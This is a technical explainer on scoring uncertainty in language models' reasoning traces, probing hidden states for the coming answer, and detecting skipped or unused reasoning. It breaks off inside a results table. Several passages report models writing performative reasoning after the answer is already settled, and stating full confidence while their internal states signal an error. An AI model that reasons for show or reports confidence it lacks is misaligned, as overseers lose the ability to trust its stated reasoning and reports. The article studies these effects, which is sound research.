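# Estimating uncertainty along a language model's written reasoning, and detecting when that reasoning is skipped

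## Reasoning traces, uncertainty and three kinds of skipping

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer. It breaks the problem into parts, works through them and often goes back over them. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

Language models often answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model that can answer with or without a trace, on twelve tasks ranging from commonsense questions to competition mathematics. Its average accuracy was 51.7% without a trace and 86.2% with one, but with a trace it wrote more than 10,000 characters per question on average.

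It is useful to know how likely a reasoning trace is to have ended in a right answer, and whether the text contributed to that answer. Xu and colleagues claim progress on both. They report that signals from a few positions can be used to estimate the reliability of a whole trace, and that a simple rule can identify questions that don't need written reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. Judging these claims requires some terms, most of which describe how a model produces text.

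### How a model writes a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries or more. It writes one token at a time, each time passing the question and everything written so far through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so each token in a trace has more than 300,000 numbers across all layers.

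The model then converts the last layer's hidden state at the newest position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model draws a token from the distribution or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

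Once the model has written "42", the "42" is part of the input at every later step, and later steps can build on it. A trace can therefore hold intermediate results, though the model may not use them.

A hidden state is a vector that people cannot interpret directly, so researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from it. They record hidden states from many traces, label each one (for instance, with the trace's final answer), train the probe on the labeled states, and test it on questions left out of the training data. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the final answer while the model is still writing the trace.

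A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. It can also be unclear which information the probe has found. If a probe outputs "50" at the position just before the model writes "50", it may have detected the final answer or only the next token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) treats these as two signals that need to be separated.

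### Three scores for a whole trace

The model computes next-token distributions as it writes, so collecting them takes almost no extra compute. Each of the three standard trace scores reduces these distributions to one number. The tokens of the trace are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and $P(w \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry $w$ at position $i$, given everything before it.

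The average negative log-likelihood looks only at the tokens that the model actually wrote:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and an improbable one adds a lot. Many papers instead report perplexity, $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$, which ranks traces in the same order.

Average entropy looks at the whole distribution, whichever token came out of it. With $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary:

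$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{w\in\mathcal{V}} P(w\mid x_{<i})\log P(w\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.

A model working out how many pencils are in 3 boxes of 14 might write "That gives 42 pencils". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each of the four token positions has only one alternative token. Logarithms are natural.

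| Token written | Probability | Rival token | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.50 | This (0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| gives | 0.20 | makes (0.80) | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 42 | 0.99 | 32 (0.01) | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| pencils | 0.90 | items (0.10) | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| **Average** | | | **0.604** | **0.394** |

The perplexity is $e^{0.604}$, or about 1.83. The row for "gives" shows how the two scores differ. The sampled word happened to be the less likely one, so its negative log-likelihood is high, but the entropy at that position would have been 0.500 with either word.

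Self-certainty is newer. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, wanted a cheap way to pick the best of many sampled answers, and proposed measuring how far each distribution lies from the uniform one, in which every token has the same probability:

$$\mathrm{SC} = -\frac{1}{N|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{w\in\mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\cdot P(w\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

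Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the uniform distribution to the model's own. It is zero when the model's distribution is uniform and grows as that distribution becomes more peaked. High self-certainty therefore indicates confidence, unlike high entropy or high negative log-likelihood, which indicate a lack of confidence.

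Because every vocabulary entry counts equally in the inner sum, self-certainty depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give a self-certainty of 0.43, while (0.7, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) give 1.32, about three times as much. The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.70. If the model writes the leading token, the negative log-likelihood stays the same, because that token has a probability of 0.7 in both cases.

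Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty because it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives they compared. On competition mathematics problems, perplexity favoured responses that contained no answer.

Entropy can also fail to distinguish a confident choice from a tie. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In the first, the model gives probability 0.95 to "the" and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over all remaining tokens. In the second, it gives 0.5 to "the" and 0.5 to "a". The entropy is about 1.07 bits in the first case and exactly 1 bit in the second (a bit is the unit when the logarithm has base 2). The simpler quantity $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, does distinguish them. It is 0.0475 in the first case and 0.25, its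 maximum, in the second.

### The next word and the final answer

In the pencil example, "42" is the only token that carries the arithmetic, and it contributes 0.010 to a total negative log-likelihood of 2.418. Nearly all the rest comes from choices of phrasing, such as "that" or "this" and "gives" or "makes", so the score mostly measures uncertainty about wording.

The same problem arises with short factual answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, use the example of asking for the capital of France. "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" state the same fact but get different token-level scores because the words differ. Even if every reply a model might give names Paris, the model can look uncertain when its probability is spread over many phrasings. One remedy is to sample several answers and measure how far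 they agree in meaning, but generating them all takes more compute.

Tokens can also be easy to predict while the final answer is still uncertain. In the Parity task, the model has to determine whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. A typical trace goes through the digits one by one and keeps a running count, and Xu and colleagues found that most of its tokens have low entropy. But the answer isn't settled until the last digit. Their probe for the final answer did no better than chance until the count was complete, when its accuracy jumped above 90%.

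A rise in entropy doesn't have one fixed meaning either. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual account, in which entropy is low in stock phrases and simple calculations and high at forks, where several continuations are viable and the choice shapes what comes next. *ARES* (2025), which concerns models that adapt the amount of reasoning to the problem, reports that single-token entropy often reflects trivial ambiguity over punctuation and function words, so a high-entropy token is only a possible fork. It also reports that a "but" or "however" that changes the direction of the whole argument may have very low entropy.

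Grünefeld and colleagues measure the two uncertainties separately. At every position they compute their measures once with the next token as the target ("trace uncertainty") and once with the model's eventual answer as the target ("answer uncertainty"). The second computation needs an extra pass through the model at each step, and it can only be done once the answer is finished.

### Ranking and calibration

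A trace score is only as good as its record against known answers, and there are two ways of keeping that record.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank traces no better than chance, and 1 means every correct trace outranks every wrong one.

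Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated system gives 80% confidence, 80% are right.

Calibration is easy to confuse with ranking, which is what AUROC measures. A system that gives every correct trace a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 has a perfect AUROC but is badly calibrated. A system that gives every trace 0.7, on a test where 70% of the traces are correct, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because its scores don't separate correct traces from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues describe AUROC values closer to 1 as "better calibration", but they measured ranking. Calibration has its own error measures, and a score that ranks well still has to be converted before it can be read as a probability.

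AUROC also offers a check on the worry about wording. Grünefeld and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer, using Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. Features of trace uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.781, and features of answer uncertainty reached 0.682. Next-token uncertainty may be full of noise about phrasing, but there is evidently a good deal in it besides noise. (Their features describe the shape of the uncertainty along the trace, so the result does not vindicate a plain average.)

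### Three kinds of skipping

Besides reliability, it matters whether the written reasoning was needed, used and complete. People often say a model "skips" its reasoning without distinguishing three different situations. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils there are in total, given 3 boxes of 14 pencils and 8 loose ones.

| Situation | What the model writes | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing skipped | 3 × 14 = 42. 42 + 8 = 50. Answer: 50 | The answer depended on the working |
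| Leaving out the chain | Answer: 50 | The operator, or an automatic routing rule, had the model answer without written reasoning |
| Unused chain | 3 × 14 = 42. 42 + 8 = 50. Answer: 50 | The model wrote the working, but the answer did not depend on it |
| Omitted step | There are 3 boxes of 14, and 8 loose pencils. That makes 50. Answer: 50 | The argument needs 3 × 14 = 42, and the line is missing |

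Leaving out the chain is a deliberate decision, so there is nothing to detect afterwards. The difficulty is deciding beforehand when to leave it out, because the saved computation is worthwhile only if the model would still answer correctly.

An unused chain is harder to detect, because its text can be identical to that of a used chain, as it is in the table. Reading is therefore not enough, and someone has to change the text, for instance by replacing the 42 with 45 and letting the model continue. An answer of 53 would show that the model was using the written number. An answer of 50 would suggest that it was not, though the model might also have noticed the error and redone the sum.

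*Reasoning Theater* (2026) documents a related pattern, which it calls performative reasoning. A probe can sometimes read a confident final answer from the model's internal activations almost as soon as the trace begins, while the text continues for a long time as if the question were still open. This makes it more likely that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, but it doesn't prove it, because an answer that a probe can read early could still depend on later steps.

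By contrast, a reader who knows what the argument requires can spot an omitted step from the text alone. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls one or more missing steps between adjacent written ones a "Thought Leap", and distinguishes it from factual error because every line may be true and the answer right. The gap doesn't show whether the model computed 42 internally without writing it down, or whether the answer depended on the lines it did write, so a chain can omit steps and also have no effect on the answer.

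Papers use the word "bypass" for different things. Xu and colleagues use "CoT bypass" to mean leaving out the chain. Their rule stops the trace after its first few tokens and has the model answer directly. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) use the word for a chain that the model writes but does not use. They overwrite the hidden states at the chain's positions with ones from a run that had no chain, and record how much less probable the reference answer becomes. They then compare this drop with the drop from overwriting randomly chosen positions elsewhere. The comparison gives an index between 0 and 1, and bypass is 1 minus the index. They warn that a high bypass value at one layer does not prove that the chain went unused, since the model may have copied what it needed from the chain to other positions at an earlier layer.

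So Xu and colleagues' bypass rate counts questions that got no full chain, while Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' bypass value requires a chain to test. *Bypass Observation* (2026) uses "bypass" in another sense. Its "bypass chain-of-thought" is a series of text readouts that a separate observing module makes from the model's layers. The paper compares these readouts to film subtitles, which can be edited without changing the film.

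## Reading the coming answer from hidden states

Some researchers train probes to predict which answer a model will give, and others train them to predict whether that answer will be right. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the preprint version of the study described above, used the first kind of probe and found that on multi-step problems the answer could not be predicted until the trace was nearly finished. But studies that predict correctness report a clear signal within the first few tokens. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each probe learned to predict.

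### How Tele-Lens works

Xu and colleagues' probe, Tele-Lens, builds on an older technique called the logit lens. The logit lens feeds a hidden state from a middle layer directly into the model's output head, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into logits. This shows roughly which token the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Tele-Lens adds a small trained network before the head so that the output predicts the final answer instead.

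For one position in a Qwen3-32B trace, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Record the hidden state $H$ at one layer, a vector of 5,120 numbers.
2. Multiply it by a matrix $A$, which compresses it to 256 numbers, and apply GELU, a smooth function that pushes most negative values close to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a second matrix $B$, which expands it to 5,120 numbers again.
4. Pass this new vector through the model's own output head $L$ to get logits.
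5. Turn the logits of the 20 tokens that can serve as answers into probabilities.

In symbols:

$$\tilde{H} = \mathrm{GELU}(HA)\,B, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{H}L)$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form a low-rank adapter of rank 256, while the output head stays frozen. The adapter has about 2.6 million trainable parameters per layer, compared with 26 million for a full 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. A smaller probe is less able to memorise its training questions.

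The 20 answer tokens include option letters, digits, "even" and "odd", and "YES" and "NO". Every possible answer must be a single token known in advance, so the probe can't handle an essay, a program or even a free-form mathematical expression. Xu and colleagues turned three sets of mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4.1 to write plausible wrong options. The training label for each hidden state was the answer the probed model went on to give, right or wrong.

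They used twelve tasks in three groups. Parity, Cycle and Subsum need explicit step-by-step work. (Cycle asks whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, and Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list without taking neighbouring numbers.) Five more tasks cover mathematics and logic puzzles, and the remaining four test knowledge and reading. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on some of them shows how differently they depend on a trace:

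| Task | Random guessing | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| Subsum | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% |

Each task had up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems. Storing every hidden state would have taken too much space, so Xu and colleagues kept only those from 5% of the positions in Qwen3-32B's training traces, a total of 2.4 million hidden states per layer.

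They also studied a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training it on the same twelve tasks with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format. Its traces averaged about 1,300 characters, roughly an eighth of the length of Qwen3-32B's. They treated it as an upper bound because they reasoned that a model trained on these tasks should plan at least as far ahead as a general one.

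### When the answer becomes readable

On Parity the answer appears abruptly. Xu and colleagues measured the average probability that the probe gives to the final answer just after the trace counts each digit:

| Model | 3 steps before the end | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Count complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

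Parity is an extreme case, though, because knowing most of the count barely helps. In an example that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit fills 18 of the 41 places. At that rate, someone who knew the exact count with two digits still to come would guess the final parity correctly about 51% of the time. Parity therefore could not have revealed an answer that forms gradually. But the flat stretch is good evidence that the model had not silently worked out the whole count from the question, which fits its chance-level accuracy when it answers without written reasoning.

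On the Cycle task, the answer becomes readable only after the trace has completed a path or a loop. On mathematics and logic puzzles, the probe is confident at only a few positions, usually near the end. But on commonsense and knowledge questions, its accuracy climbs within the first few tokens.

Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a vague gist. On almost every task, the best reading from the opening positions was less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers with its thinking mode switched off, and they take this as a sign that the model has no precise hidden plan. The signal is still good enough for their rule for leaving out the chain. The accuracy comparison favors the model, though, because a model answering directly can use all its layers and every word of the question, while the probe gets one vector from one layer. The probe could be less accurate even if the model held a firm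 answer somewhere else.

*Reasoning Theater* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Linear probes applied to a single position stayed near chance. Attention probes, which take a learned weighted average over all the hidden states so far, could predict the final answer from early in the trace on MMLU questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same probes began near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote.

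Tele-Lens finds an early signal from single positions on knowledge questions, perhaps because its adapter is not linear, but its accuracy is best treated as a lower bound on what can be read from the hidden states. *Reasoning Theater* found that, within the DeepSeek-R1 family, answers to MMLU questions could be read earlier in larger models, probably because larger models can answer more of the questions without reasoning. This also weakens the idea that a trained 7B model sets an upper bound.

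### Later tokens and the length of the trace

A model might plan its route without knowing where it leads, so Xu and colleagues tried two other targets.

For the first, they used the probe to predict the next eight tokens of the trace. They added a learned vector to the hidden state to indicate how many tokens ahead to predict, and counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. With the trained 7B model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined, fastest on knowledge questions. It stayed higher at longer distances on Parity and Cycle, where the traces follow a template. A Cycle trace from this model is a numbered list of edges, so some of its tokens are predictable from the format alone. Accuracy was much lower with Qwen3-32B, whose traces are less rigidly structured.

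The second target was the total length of the trace, predicted by a regression layer that outputs one number and replaces the output head. If the model had planned the whole trace at the start, its first hidden states should indicate roughly how long the trace will be. On most tasks, the predicted and actual lengths were only weakly related.

The strong correlations on Parity and Subsum, the apparent exceptions, could come from input length. A model that goes through a sequence item by item writes more when the sequence is longer, and the sequence's length is visible in the question, so the probe could predict a long trace from a long input. The prediction was unreliable on Cycle, where trace length depends on the distance between the two chosen points, which can't be determined from the number of edges. Dong and colleagues had earlier reported that the first hidden states predict the number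 of reasoning steps. Input length could account for part of a result like that, so a probe for trace length needs to outperform a predictor that uses only the length of the question.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B attempt 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half of them easy and half hard. He then trained linear probes to predict from the start of each trace whether the answer would be correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens, while next-token entropy and length together reached only 0.59 after eight tokens.

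The first four tokens of a Qwen3 trace, which may be something like "Okay, let's see", contain almost no mathematics, so whatever the probe detects must come mostly from the question. Difficulty is a likely signal. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only which half a problem came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. That predictor would score 0.5 within either half, but the four-token probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. The probe evidently detects more than the two labels, though some of what it detects may be differences in difficulty within each half.

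The AUROC unexpectedly falls as the probe gets more of the trace. David attributes this to selection. Short traces drop out when they finish, so only 566 of the original 1,500 remain at 512 tokens, and most of those are for hard problems that the model gets wrong. Within each half, the probe's accuracy stays nearly constant.

A more serious problem is that David stopped every trace at 512 tokens. When Xu and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 98.3% of their multiple-choice version of similar problems, and its traces averaged almost 10,000 characters, several times what fits into 512 tokens. David's accuracy figures imply about 620 wrong answers, and 566 traces reached the limit. Many of the traces he counted as wrong may therefore have been unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting whether the model would finish within the limit.

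Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) go further in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claiming that models detect their own errors and express confidence anyway. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the hidden states of 100 mathematics traces. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model not trained specifically for reasoning, the classifier separated correct traces from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.953 when it used the hidden state at the end of the trace. With the state after the first written step it reached 0.787, while a classifier given only that step's words reached 0.590. The 0.787 figure comes from 89 traces and has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.634 to 0.840.

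In one example, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day. Asked for the weekly total, the model correctly computes 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe gives the finished trace an error score of 0.932. Across all traces, the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

"Detecting an error" fairly describes what the probe does on a finished trace, but it fits the first step less well. In the cow problem the first step is correct, so a probe that gives a warning there is predicting a later error.

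Yuan and colleagues checked whether their probe merely recognises hard problems. They generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces of the same problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the average error score was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for right ones. The difference was similar for two other models but slight for a 14-billion-parameter one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model they tested, right traces scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.447, from 14 problems). This is some evidence of a signal beyond difficulty in ordinary models, but there is none yet for a reasoning model. The signal also seems specific to mathematics, since probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge science questions.

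### Which answer, and whether it is right

A probe can predict that a model will probably get a question wrong without being able to predict which answer it will give. Xu and colleagues left Parity, Cycle and Subsum out of their reliability tests because uncertainty on these tasks follows the length of the input. On Parity, a probe might therefore detect a long digit sequence and predict that the model will probably miscount, but still be unable to predict whether it will answer "even" or "odd". The results of David and of Yuan and colleagues do not contradict a short planning horizon, because neither study tried to predict the answer itself.

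Other studies did try to predict the answer from hidden states, and some succeeded before the model had written anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on four tasks with two possible answers. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token before the trace predicted the coming answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sports was plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe can predict whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, in some cases before its first reasoning token.

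These findings mostly fit those of Xu and colleagues. Cox and colleagues' models gained most from writing a trace on logical deduction, and the early probe also did worst on that task. In both studies, the answer can be read early if the model could have given it straight away, but not until late if the model has to work it out.

The strength of the early signal on knowledge questions is still disputed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* used an attention probe over everything written so far to predict Qwen3-8B's final option letter on MMLU. On the 242 questions with positions both before and after the final letter first appeared in the trace, the probe's accuracy was 0.731 before that appearance and 0.900 after it. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it had not simply learned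 to solve the questions. "Vague gist" seems to understate a signal this strong. The short horizon is well supported for multi-step problems, but on knowledge questions Tele-Lens probably misses some of what the model has already settled.

### What a readable answer does not show

A late spike may reflect the word the model is about to write rather than a settled answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the two with a synthetic puzzle in which the model considers several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate with an accuracy of 0.966, while a probe for the final answer had an accuracy of only 0.221, against a chance level of 0.186. Accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and 0.857 one token before. Xu and colleagues' spike on Parity comes just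 before the trace states its result, so some of it may also reflect the coming word. Their probe has no second target that would separate this effect from a settled answer.

To learn whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. Yuan and colleagues tried to put their error signal to work in four ways:

- They subtracted the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states while the model was writing.
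- They generated up to twelve traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score.
- They asked the model to revise its answer.
- They replaced hidden states with ones from a correct trace of the same problem, or blended the two.

| Intervention | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the error direction, best setting | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Lowest error score of 12 traces (majority vote in brackets) | 0.62 (0.75) | 0.70 (0.75) |
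| Always revising | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.67 |
| Replacing with states from a correct trace | 0.65 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Blending the two states equally | 0.65 → 0.00 | 0.33 → 0.07 |

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The experiments can't rule out a causal role, because choosing among finished traces and asking for a revision don't alter hidden states, so neither can show whether the model uses the signal. With the smaller model, at least one of the twelve traces was correct for 88% of the problems, yet choosing among them with the probe did far worse than a simple majority vote. The probe separates right from wrong well across problems but poorly among attempts at the same problem, so it is probably relying heavily on problem difficulty.

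Blending did change hidden states, but it mixed states from two different texts into something the model would never produce on its own. An accuracy of zero shows that the mixture broke the model's output, but not what the original state was doing. In the same test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. That model's figures are all consistent with a test of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers, too few to be evidence either way. A more basic problem is that a signal that an answer is wrong need not contain the right answer, so removing the signal might not correct anything even if the model does use it.

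Interventions on the answer itself have worked better. Cox and colleagues took the average difference between hidden states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. However, they applied the change at every token, including the answer, so they may have changed the final word directly. The method also had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried. Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped between 7% and 79% of tool-calling decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

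*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on a finding by Mehrafarin and colleagues, who transplanted hidden states from a trace into another run of the model and could recover the correct answer even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues' failed transplants therefore don't establish a general rule about reasoning.

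*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* adds an exploratory test that distinguishes the candidate the model is about to name from its final answer. The test replaced the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the hidden state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

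## Scoring a whole trace from a few positions

Most tokens in a reasoning trace are easy to predict. Xu and colleagues call these "syntactic fillers", words that keep a sentence grammatical without affecting the argument. They suspect that averaging over every token hides the few places where the reasoning could have gone wrong, so they propose scoring a trace from a small number of positions, which they call pivots. They call this idea the Wooden Barrel principle, because a chain of reasoning is only as reliable as its weakest steps, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

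A small example shows how an average can hide a weak step. Trace A has nine tokens with an entropy of 0.1 and one with an entropy of 2.0. Trace B has ten tokens with an entropy of 0.3. The averages are 0.29 and 0.30, so A looks very slightly more reliable. The maxima are 2.0 and 0.3, which puts A far behind. Averaging only the *k* highest values gives everything in between:

| k | Trace A | Trace B |
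|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10 (all tokens) | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Real traces are much longer, which makes the dilution worse. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, one position with an entropy of 2.0 among others at 0.1 raises the average from 0.100 to 0.101. If the model's phrasing became slightly looser and every token's entropy rose by 0.01, the average would rise about ten times as much.

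This arithmetic shows that an average can miss a weak step. It doesn't show that weak steps decide whether the answer is right. Suppose that every step has to be correct and that step $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = \prod_i p_i \le \min_i p_i$$

A chain is at most as likely to succeed as its weakest step, but the other steps also lower its chances. A chain with one step at 0.5 and 99 steps at 0.999 succeeds 45% of the time. A chain of 100 steps at 0.99 succeeds only 37% of the time, even though no single step is weak. Judging a chain by its weakest step therefore works well when a few steps carry most of the risk, but poorly when the risk is spread evenly.

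Reasoning models also recheck their work. In one Parity trace that Xu and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B counts nine sevens, then lists every digit by position and counts the sevens again. A mistake in the first count would not have made the final answer wrong.

The hypothesis does not necessarily follow from the model's short planning horizon, although Xu and colleagues present it that way. A model that looks only one step ahead could still take a hundred equally risky steps. The hypothesis needs separate evidence, and the evidence they offer is how well the resulting scores rank right and wrong traces.

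### Two procedures that keep opposite positions

The first procedure uses Tele-Lens, their probe for the final answer.

1. At every position $i$ of the finished trace, run the probe to get a probability $p_{i,c}$ for each of the 20 possible answer tokens $c$.
2. Compute the answer entropy, $h_i = -\sum_c p_{i,c}\log p_{i,c}$.
3. Keep the $k$ positions where $h_i$ is **lowest**.
4. Average $h_i$ over those positions. A lower average means a more reliable trace.

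The second procedure needs no probe and no fixed list of answers, only the next-token distributions.

1. At every position, compute an uncertainty $u_i$. It can be the next-token entropy, the negative log-probability of the token the model wrote (the basis of perplexity), or self-certainty with its sign reversed.
2. Keep the $k$ positions where $u_i$ is **highest**.
3. Average $u_i$ over those positions. A lower average again means a more reliable trace.

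Both procedures have to compute the signal at every position before they can pick any, so the model still has to write the whole trace, even if a few positions represent it.

The two procedures select positions from opposite ends of the uncertainty range, which is easy to miss because they look alike and their scores are read the same way. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues specify "top-k most certain positions" for the probe and "top-k most uncertain positions" for the general measures. If both rules ran on the entropies in the example above, with *k* = 5, the probe's rule would score A at 0.10 and B at 0.30, making A look more trustworthy. The general measures' rule would score A at 0.48 and B at 0.30, making B look more trustworthy.

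Only the second rule looks for short staves. The probe rule measures the tallest ones.

The reversal makes sense. Answer entropy is high through much of a trace because the model hasn't finished working. On Parity, the probe is split between "even" and "odd" until the count is complete, whether or not the model is counting correctly. Averaging the highest answer entropies would therefore give nearly every Parity trace about the same score. The lowest entropies show how sure the model became once it had an answer.

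But that is a different hypothesis from the barrel. Suppose the probe confidently predicts option B for the first half of a trace, then becomes uncertain, then confidently predicts option C for the last twenty tokens. With *k* = 5, this trace could get the same score as one where the probe confidently predicts C throughout. A score based on weak points ought to differ between the two.

Xu and colleagues also compared where the two rules pick positions on their trained 7B model. The probe's positions cluster near the end of the trace, while those with the highest next-token entropy are spread along all of it. They take this as a reason to combine the two signals in future work. A simpler interpretation is that the probe score comes close to measuring the model's confidence in its final answer. If so, the probability the model gives to the answer token might work nearly as well and takes no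 extra computation to record, but their main comparison doesn't include it.

The choice of layer adds to this suspicion. For the uncertainty experiment they used the probe on the model's last layer, although they had found that layers between the middle and the end predict the final answer better. Their planning analysis of the same model used layer 21 of 28. The last layer feeds the next-token distribution, so a probe there is probably the most likely to detect the coming word instead of a settled answer.

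One detail of the second procedure needs checking in the code. Xu and colleagues write that they select the positions with the highest "entropy / self-certainty" as the most uncertain ones. This works for entropy, but self-certainty, as Kang and colleagues define it, is highest where the model is most certain, so the same rule would select the most certain positions. The wording may just be loose, since software often reverses the sign. For example, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty* returns the negative of the average divergence, so a higher output means more uncertainty. The self-certainty results test the barrel idea as intended if the experiment's code also reverses the sign, but they test its opposite if the code uses the raw values. The slides suggest that the sign was reversed, but they don't confirm it.

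### Results with the probe

Xu and colleagues tested the probe score on nine tasks with the trained 7B model. GSM8K has school word problems, MATH and AIME have competition problems, Zebra has logic-grid puzzles, and MuSR has deduction problems set in long stories. QuALITY has questions about passages from stories and articles. The first three AUROC columns are for averages over the whole trace.

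| Task | Perplexity | Entropy | Self-certainty | Probe, k = 5 | Probe, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MATH | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AIME | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| MuSR | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
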